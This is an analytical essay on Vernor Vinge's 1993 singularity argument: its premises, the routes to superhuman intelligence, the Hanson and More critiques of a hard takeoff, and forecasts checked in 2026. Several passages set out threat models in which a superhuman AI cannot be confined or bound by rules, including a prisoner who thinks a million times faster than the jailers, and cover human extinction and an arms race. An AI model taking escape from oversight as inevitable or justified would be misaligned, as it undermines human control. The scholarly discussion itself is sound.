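# Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay: its case from unpredictability and competition

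## What does the 1993 essay argue, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces intelligence greater than any human's, and change becomes so fast and strange that existing ways of understanding the world stop working. The best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a short essay from March 1993 by the American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1944–2024). Vinge (1993) argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, that competition would defeat any attempt to prevent its creation, and that nobody could foresee the world afterward. Superhuman intelligence means any mind that exceeds the best human intellect, whether it is a machine, a human or a mixture of the two. Vinge called the creation of such a mind, and the change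 that follows, the Singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, but Vinge's use of the word doesn't require that.

### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He had been interested in enhanced minds since the 1960s, and his second published story, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), imagines a brain connected directly to computerised data. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that if anyone ever achieved a human-equivalent intelligence, things would be very different very soon afterwards. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be in some sense unknowable.

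Vinge put this idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his university web page. In the column, he states without qualification that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compares the transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. He also remarks that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

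The essay grew out of an invitation ten years later. Vision-21, a volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, held a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, sponsored by the Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), it took place at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and the organisers looked for keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge appeared with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Mars researcher Carol Stoker and the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger. The agency's catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), describes the purpose as interdisciplinary thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. Organisers looking that far ahead were asking for speculation, and Vinge's paper is speculative. It fills about a dozen printed pages, cites novels alongside research articles,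 and passes quickly over several steps that a journal referee would have queried.

A slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shorter text that also circulates, omits the abstract and several asides, including a reference to the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* and a paragraph on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. It keeps every step of the main argument.

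### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

Vinge credited two predecessors and thought that each had missed something. The earlier was John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. The evidence for his view is slight. It is one sentence of paraphrase in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. The sentence recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life, and says these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things, but the passage does not mention thinking machines.

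Vinge objected that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. The distinction affects what would count as evidence for the Singularity. On von Neumann's version, human inventions might make the future unrecognisable if they came fast enough, but Vinge's version requires something other than a human mind to do the inventing.

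Vinge took the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good's 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which the essay quotes at length, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting explosion would leave human intellect far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century.

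Vinge accepted Good's intelligence explosion but objected to his condition that the machine be docile. By stating the condition, Good had at least shown that docility needed an argument, but Vinge thought he had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be a tool for humans any more than humans are tools for rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This comparison relies on the gap in ability between people and animals. It is not yet an argument, because it leaves open whether a machine designed by people might stay docile despite such a gap.

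### The argument as numbered premises

Vinge wrote in continuous prose and did not number his steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Several routes lead to superhuman intelligence.
2. Once superhuman intelligence exists, progress runs away.
3. People cannot predict what follows (the unpredictability claim).
4. Competition ensures that someone builds superhuman intelligence, if it can be built (the competition claim).
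5. Nobody can safely confine a superhuman intelligence or bind it with rules.

Therefore the human era ends, and perhaps very badly.

Vinge supported some of these steps better than others. For premise 1 he argued from trends. He listed four routes, through computers, networks, human-computer interfaces and biology, and noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. On that basis he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge also asserted, without argument, that if a machine can equal a human, there is little doubt that people could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

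Premise 2 combines Good's reasoning with an analogy from evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because variations have to be tested in the real world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge suggested that a machine that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it does not show how long the acceleration would last or how abruptly it would begin.

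During the symposium's panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how a being could design something more intelligent than itself, a question the essay does not address. According to the transcript NASA printed, Vinge replied that it cannot, if designing a thing means understanding it as one understands a cabinet or a television. But he said programmers of the largest software systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, watching what worked and doing more of it. The makers of a mind produced this way would not understand it, much as parents do not understand a good deal about their children. His answer describes reasonably well how developers came to train neural networks, and it defends premise 2 better than anything in the essay.

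The unpredictability claim has the least argument behind it. The essay defines the Singularity as a point where existing models fail, and it cites science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge admitted that for what would happen a month or two after the event, he had "only analogies to point to." He chose the rise of humankind, and was still using that analogy in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a collection of early predictions at Elon University. In the interview, he explained that he called the event a singularity because things beyond it are completely unknowable. His recollection of the 1982 panel comes closer to giving a reason, which is that the ideas driving events would no longer be human.

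Vinge supported the competition claim with an argument about incentives. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law or custom against it only guarantees that somebody else develops it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood and feared the threat. The only prohibition the essay mentions is the fictional one in *Dune*, and Vinge did not examine any technology that real governments had tried to restrict.

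In premise 5, Vinge responds to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and still use their results. Vinge challenged the idea of barriers with a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would then favour the rival. This argument against rules depends on premise 4, the claim about competition. If competition proved weaker than Vinge supposed, safe but less able machines might survive, and the part of premise 5 about rules would fail.

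The essay's conclusion has two parts. The first, that the human era will end, follows fairly directly from the premises, in the sense that humans would no longer direct events. The claim that it will end badly requires a further step. Vinge wrote that things could get "pretty bad". He named physical extinction as one possibility and, as an analogy, asked readers to think of the ways people treat animals.

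### What changed between 1983 and 1993

Vinge added the competition claim after his 1983 *Omni* column. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini study how people argue about the future of AI and compare the column with the 1993 essay. They describe the column as the first published statement that the Singularity was inevitable, and note that it did not explain how the event would come about. Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". They find three mechanisms in the 1993 essay: the steady acceleration of technology, an eventual intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. They write that only the last was new to Vinge's argument, and that it brought in claims about the nature of human society.

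Adding competition changed the kind of argument Vinge was making. A trend in computer hardware can support a forecast, but people could still decide not to go ahead. In the essay's abstract, Vinge asks whether such progress is avoidable, and only a claim about how people and states behave can answer that; acceleration and Good's explosion cannot. In a well-known 2010 analysis, the philosopher David Chalmers traced singularity arguments to an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. Fisher and Severini think competition is important enough to add a third, a "competition explosion".

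They also class Vinge as a "strong transformationalist", their term for someone who thinks technology is bound to transform humanity radically. They contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks this is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The label suits the *Omni* column better than the essay, where Vinge introduces the competition claim with the conditional "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He left open whether nature might prevent the Singularity, but denied that people could choose to stop it.

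In the panel discussion, Vinge extended his argument about competition from the builders to the machines. Krueger saw no reason for computers to compete with one another, and suspected that unless they were programmed to compete, they would simply cooperate and stagnate. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators had a motive for making them competitive.

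### The qualifications

In the section on whether the Singularity can be avoided, Vinge first conceded that it may never happen. He cited the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, then reported on a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case 1992 hardware could fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

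Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come if that last group was right, or if Penrose or Searle was. In that case, he wrote, one symptom would be that hardware performance began to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would then have very powerful computers that never "wake up", and people would probably regard the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. He took this picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had written in 1969 that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his own projections.

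Although Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, he observed that humans are the ones who start it and that even the largest avalanche begins with small things. He concluded that people have some freedom to set the "initial conditions" and make the outcome less hostile, though he conceded that the right nudge may be hard to identify. His own candidate was intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellect through computers, networks or interfaces instead of building a separate machine mind. He had hoped that IA would prove clearly safer, but after listing many possible projects he gave up that hope and claimed only that it might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge himself worried that human minds carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and he thought a mind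 built from scratch might turn out to be kinder.

Vinge ended the essay by asking what people should want if they could shape the Singularity as they pleased. He answered that humans should become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to remain as they were. Even then, he expected minds that could merge, copy parts of themselves and grow until they had little in common with the people they had once been. This seemed to him in some ways the fulfilment of old dreams and in others much like his worst case. He declined to choose between these views because he thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

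## Do several routes make superhuman intelligence more certain?

Vinge supported his first premise by pointing to decades of steady improvement in hardware and to the several ways of reaching superhuman intelligence, which he called "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". Having several routes can add confidence because only one has to work, but it adds less if they could all fail for the same reason. On Vinge's own account, at least three of them could.

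### The four routes

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. The one most people imagine is a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might also "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. The network and interface routes are forms of intelligence amplification (IA), which Vinge thought was very likely a much easier route than building a machine mind.

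Vinge reasoned that the hardest development problems were already solved in human beings, so enhancing people ought to be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine to match. He cited a precedent that he admitted was conjectural, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. He also thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. That may have been true, but such tests are designed for people working alone.

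The essay lists projects that might advance IA. One would give people displays and controls for hill-climbing problems, in which a program searches for the best solution through repeated small improvements, so that human intuition could help guide the search. Another would link computers directly to the brain. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. Tapping the optic nerve at a million bits per second would be far harder, because it would require detailed knowledge of the visual system and a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. Programs could already beat almost everyone at chess, but he doubted that much work had gone into how a person might use that power to play even better.

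The brain-link project exposes a weakness in the argument that IA is easier. A person already has a working mind, but engineers still have to connect something to it. The journalist John Horgan described the state of that work in an article for *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Surgeons still had to insert electrodes through holes drilled in the skull, which risked infection, and the neural-prosthesis researcher Andrew Schwartz told him that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories.

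### How much do the extra routes add?

Vinge gave no probabilities for his four routes to superhuman intelligence, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each route has a 40% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 87%, much higher than the 40% for any single route.

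Now suppose that every route needs hardware to keep improving, and that there is a 60% chance it will. For each route to keep its 40% chance overall, it must have a two-in-three chance of succeeding if hardware keeps improving, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. In that case all four routes fail only once in 81 times, but they all fail if hardware stops improving. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.6 × 80/81, or 59%. Two routes would already give 53%, and no number of additional routes could raise the chance above 60%.

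The 1993 essay falls between these two cases, because Vinge wrote that only machine minds, networks and interfaces depend largely on hardware. The probability that all three fail is about 42%, made up of a 40% chance that hardware stalls and a 2% chance that it advances but all three fail anyway. If biological enhancement has an independent 40% chance of success, the probability that at least one of the four routes succeeds is about 75%.

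Vinge later qualified the exception. In notes he added for a 2003 reprint of the essay, he remarked that the biological route also depends on hardware, "although in an indirect way". In his contribution to the *IEEE Spectrum* report, he explains that biologists would need computers for bioinformatics, the analysis of large sets of biological data. He is right, but biology should still be treated differently from the other routes. Without better computers, biologists would be slower and less likely to succeed, but they could continue. If biological enhancement had a 50% chance with continued hardware progress and a 25% chance without it, its overall chance would still be 40%, and the total would be about 69%.

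| Which routes need hardware progress | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| All except biological enhancement | 75% |
| All, but biological enhancement only partly | 69% |
| All, completely | 59% |

More routes never make success less likely, so Vinge's inference is sound to that extent. He never claimed that the routes were independent, but in notes for a talk to AI researchers he still called the breadth of projects that might lead to the Singularity one of the strongest arguments for its likelihood (Vinge, 2010). He also described the paths there as "concurrent and interacting". Interaction can help, as when a technique from one field solves a problem in another, but it can also spread a setback from one field to others.

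The number of routes also depends on how one divides them. Vinge listed five scenarios in 2008 and four again in 2010, but by then biological enhancement was no longer listed separately and he had added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked processors. Splitting one route into two and giving each the original 40% raises the calculated overall probability without changing anything in the world.

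Some routes are also so loosely specified that they add to the probability of superhuman intelligence partly by lowering the standard for what counts. Vinge admitted in 2008 that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people could still argue about whether the Singularity had happened. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought this version had happened centuries ago.

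### What could block every route?

Two of the possible obstacles Vinge named were philosophical. Searle argued in 1980 that a computer manipulating symbols by rules doesn't understand them, however good its answers are. Penrose argued in 1989 that human thought, and mathematical insight in particular, involves something no algorithm can reproduce.

Vinge conceded more than he needed to when he allowed that either argument might rule out the Singularity. Searle's argument concerns understanding, and a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still bring about the changes Vinge described. Penrose's argument would limit what machines can do, but it does not obviously apply to a human brain improved by drugs or working closely with a computer, because the brain could still supply the insight. Having several routes is therefore an advantage against such objections.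 In a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to an online discussion list in September 1998, Vinge said that uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, likewise "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments".

The disagreement at the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop was about hardware, so it affected more of the routes. Estimates there of the gap between computers and the brain ranged from three to ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would close the smallest gap in about 20 years, around 2012, and the largest in about 66 years, around 2058. The majority's estimate of ten to forty years gives 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's own window of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside that range. His forecast therefore followed the middle opinion at a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", whose participants, he noted, had little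 sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence.

The larger gap would delay a machine mind by several decades but would not by itself rule one out. Vinge's pessimistic case also required hardware to stop improving before the gap closed. That is the shared failure in the worked example, and it would hold back machine minds, networks and interfaces together.

### Software becomes the main doubt

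Vinge came to think that he had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity. In his 2003 notes, he described it as the possibility that people might have enough raw computing power and still be unable to organise it into something superhuman. He had already named this worry "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" in 1998, in a reply to critics whose comments Hanson had collected. The name plays on Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Vinge's counterpoint is that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

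If hardware power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what machines could do. Over twenty years, hardware would improve a thousandfold while software gained only ten equal steps. Vinge offered this principle as a guess at what analysts in 2050 would say if the Singularity had failed to arrive, not as a true principle. He called his own wording "a bungle" because it gave no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

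In the September 1998 message, Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called any such bet "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very sudden transition arising from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small connected processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. IA came third, tied with "Metaman", the idea (from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock) that humanity and its technology form a single organism. So he thought a failure common to several routes was more likely than success through either IA or Metaman.

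Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gave a fuller account of how the failure would spread. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse, some so badly that they have to be abandoned. Customers then stop asking for more powerful hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails even though there is no physical barrier, and materials research stagnates for lack of better computers. This affects how one should read the 60% in the worked example, because hardware progress partly depends on whether programmers find something worthwhile to do with the hardware.

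Vinge still expected a Singularity within a few decades, driven by AI, according to a summary of the talk by its host, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). In his own notes he was slightly more guarded, calling the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. He had made the same qualification two years earlier in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), where he described the Singularity as "not at all a sure thing". A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would end work on all four routes, so avoiding such a catastrophe is another condition they share.

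### The forecast and its signposts in 2026

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, by March 2023, and this did not happen. His more specific forecast, that it would happen between 2005 and 2030, has four years left. He repeated those dates in 2003 and 2010.

The forecast looks far more reasonable in December 2026 than it did to many of the experts *IEEE Spectrum* consulted in 2008. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, also a sceptic, reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the AI company OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question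 about the equations of fluid flow. The work used up to 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 6 October the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts across many fields of mathematics, including work on the Riemann hypothesis.

These results bear on several of the signs Vinge had suggested. In 1993 he expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", and his examples of existing tools were programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which relieved people of low-level drudgery. Machines now work on some of the hardest research problems in mathematics. In 1998 he added another sign, that leading research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. An organisation that can set 10,000 agents to work on one problem has at least eased that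 shortage.

Vinge also expected true technological unemployment, in which jobs disappear and other sectors don't replace them. Mathematical proofs can't settle whether he was right, because they show which tasks a machine can perform, not how many people have work. Klainerman reports that many young mathematicians wonder whether the career still makes sense, but this is evidence only of anxiety about future jobs.

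Vinge's most successful signpost concerned software. He wrote in 1998 that he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept to deterministic engineering. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed neural networks among those methods, described programming as training or teaching, and suggested that the hardware might now be good enough. He also predicted that such software would be extremely wasteful of computing power. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data, so by his test the world has taken the path toward the Singularity.

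Experts still disagree about whether superhuman intelligence is close. In his talks of 2007 and 2010, Vinge described it as surpassing people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and Klainerman argues that AI's record falls short of this. He grants that many of the new proofs are correct, but says they do not show an ability to invent new concepts and theories, which he regards as the creative core of mathematics. His example is the equation of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees about how long this gap will last. He predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at inventing conjectures and definitions.

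Klainerman's distinction between proving theorems and forming concepts is a fair reason to say that Vinge's event has not yet occurred. Klainerman's reasons for expecting the gap to last are weaker. One is that AI systems improve only by pursuing objectives that people give them. But he accepts that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities, and one of his examples, AlphaEvolve, has improved algorithms used to train the language model on which it runs. Another is his belief that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world, and readers who don't share that belief can set this reason aside.

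Even if superhuman intelligence arrives before 2031, that would not fully confirm the reasoning behind Vinge's forecast, which relied mainly on hardware. Moravec had projected in 1988 that machines with roughly the power of a human brain would be available by 2010, and in 2010 Vinge thought hardware was still on track. No machine mind followed at once. Vinge had partly allowed for this in 1993, when he wrote that the software would involve many false starts and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. But he had no way to estimate how long the false starts would last, so his dates were less well supported than the steady growth in hardware power made them look.

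### Which route led, and what became of the chess teams

AI has advanced furthest, although Vinge had thought it much harder than intelligence amplification. The routes did interact, as he said in 2010, but AI gained most of the benefit, and the other routes contributed to it more than they competed with it. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, the network that Vinge thought might wake up. No network of tiny processors and no biological enhancement has produced anything comparable to these models.

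One IA project was tried in chess. In 1998, the year after he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced games in which each player had a computer's help. Larger "freestyle" events followed, open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. There were eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place, although the programs of the time were already stronger than any human. For those few years, Vinge's suggestion worked as he had hoped.

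The evidence from the quality of the moves is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and a nearly equal number by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the computers alone. The comparison is slightly unfair to the freestyle entrants, since many of the best computer-only games allowed more thinking time.

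Shoresh and Loewenstein also simulated such teams to find out when a weaker partner helps. They paired Maia, a program that imitates the moves of strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself, and had a "manager" choose the move whenever the two disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points against a common opponent, while the team scored 54% with a manager trained only on the results of games. They then kept Maia the same and made Leela and the opponent stronger. The team's advantage shrank, and in the two most unequal pairings neither this manager nor one with expert chess knowledge scored higher than Leela alone.

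An idealised manager that could simulate the opponent's replies still achieved gains in those pairings, mostly by using Maia sparingly. Maia, the weaker partner, could apparently still help in a few important positions, but no practical method could identify them. Maia is a limited stand-in for the human in a centaur team, who can question the program and direct its analysis as well as propose moves.

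Chess programs have improved enormously since the freestyle tournaments. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note that the strongest programs now far exceed Deep Blue. They also warn that an experiment in which people play better with a computer's help does not show that the pair plays better than the computer alone. For IA, the pair must outperform the computer alone if the human is to remain a useful part of a superhuman team.

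While preparing his 2003 notes, Vinge reread I. J. Good's 1965 article and found that Good had proposed human-computer chess teams long before Vinge did. Good had also speculated that human-machine partnerships might be an interim step toward the ultraintelligent machine. In chess, the partnership does seem to have mattered most in the years just after programs overtook the best players.

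## Would superhuman intelligence set off a sudden runaway?

Whichever route came first, Vinge expected the rest to happen fast. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that the world could be post-human within a month or two, or even a day or two. He thought it might surprise the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In his 1998 exchange with critics, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes days or months, from a soft one, in which it takes years or decades.

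### An analogy in three stages

Vinge argues for a fast transition by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests variations in the world, humans test them in their heads, and machines would run such tests much faster still. The step from animals to humans changed the method, from trial in the world to trial in the mind, but the step from humans to machines, as Vinge describes it, changes only the speed. Elsewhere in the essay he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in kind. He also insists that speed alone has limits, and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. The analogy therefore supports weak superhumanity better than strong. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the 1998 debate, partly strengthened the analogy by adding that a machine's simulations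 could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can hold in mind.

The analogy also supports only one jump in speed, and a runaway needs many. For the later jumps, Vinge relied on a separate remark that there "seems no reason" why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter timescale. This is Good's intelligence explosion argument, and it leaves sceptics to explain why the process would not continue.

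Much of the unpredictability claim depends on this speed. In a message to an online discussion list on 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines may appear within the next billion years, and that we can hardly envision what they would become. Vinge's claim was radical because it said the same change would happen within a few years. If the transition were slow, people could watch each stage, correct their ideas and look a little way ahead to the next, but they could not do so if it took only days. Vinge seems to have recognised this, since he told his critics that speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft.

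### What a runaway requires

A simple model shows when progress would run away. Suppose the first superhuman designers take 12 months to produce their successors. The successors work *s* times as fast, but the next improvement is *d* times as hard to find. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before.

Let *s* be 2. If improvements never get harder, *d* is 1 and the generations take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so the total approaches 24 months. If *d* is 1.5, they take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and the total approaches 48 months. If *d* is 2, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, so every generation takes 12 months and the total grows without limit. In general, the total approaches 12/(1 − *d*/*s*) months when *d* is smaller than *s*, and grows without limit otherwise.

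| Growth in difficulty (*d*), with *s* = 2 | Time for ten generations | Time for any number of generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 45 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 120 months | No limit |
| 2.2 | 191 months | No limit |

Physical limits on computing would stop any real series at some point, and Vinge agreed that nothing need become infinite. In the third row, designers still double in speed every year. This steady exponential growth, like that of Moore's law, would transform the world over a few decades without a sudden break. Whether there is a runaway depends on how *d* compares with *s*, and Vinge estimated neither.

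### Hanson's objection: the easy gains run out

In 1998 Hanson gave reasons to think that the difficulty of improving intelligence rises along with intelligence. He suspected that some of Vinge's readers were picturing an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter, and assuming that the job stays equally hard however smart it becomes. On that assumption, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers also improve more slowly the longer they have been at a task. Average scores on intelligence tests rose dramatically during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

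His best example was computing. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder. In the model's terms, *d* had roughly matched *s*.

Hanson also argued from economics that a faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not make it grow faster from then on. He granted that growth rates may rise with the size of the world economy, but that had been happening for millennia, so he saw no reason to expect more than a continuation of that trend.

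In his September message, Hanson summarized Vinge's claim as the idea that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he found two problems with it. First, economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though human brains got no faster. Second, computers had become enormously faster over the last century, but growth had not increased much.

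The first point does little to weaken Vinge's argument, since speed could be one cause of progress among several. The second is more serious. Finney replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking for their improvement to have a noticeable effect, and that this would change once they did most of it. Hanson answered that, even then, continuing the existing trends might give a doubling every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. That is growth of about 41% a year, far faster than anything in economic history but much slower than a takeoff lasting days.

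### More's objection: the rest of the world is slow

The philosopher Max More accepted that people would build machines with human-level intelligence but doubted that much greater intelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist, and that cognitive scientists have not managed to raise themselves to a higher level. A machine might think faster than one person, but people can divide a problem among a research community. He expected extra speed to make little difference without better ideas about intelligence, and illustrated this with Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed.

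More also separated the arrival of superhuman intelligence from its effects. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. He argued that a few such minds would barely affect the pace of the world economy, and that millions working together would bring swift improvement but no radical break. He cited the business computer, which companies had used for decades before they reorganised their work enough to raise productivity noticeably. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

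Suppose, in the model, that 3 of the first 12 months go on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, and that improvements never get harder. Ten generations then take 48 months instead of 24. Every generation takes at least three months, so progress speeds up to about four generations a year and stays there. This is a surge in More's sense, although the difference from a runaway might matter little to people living through it.

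### Vinge restates the analogy

Vinge called a near-vertical rise in progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and said he believed in it mostly by analogy with the past. He then listed the same three stages as in 1993. He referred More to this passage and added that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which "would be ever so much safer".

He feared a race between two nations with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race would come down to a final few hours in which both took very large risks, and he thought this might lead to human extinction. In another message that September, he considered a hard takeoff highly possible for AI. He thought intelligence amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it arrived.

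Hanson replied that admitting a slower transition was possible showed that Vinge was reasonable, but did "not substitute for an analysis" in favour of the radical claim. After a further exchange, he gave up, concluding that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of his concept of the Singularity and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. This conclusion was fair, because repeating the analogy did not answer the reasons Hanson and More had given for why the process might slow down. But neither side had measurements of machines doing research, because machines at the time could do little of it.

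### AI research speeds up

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Its team reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

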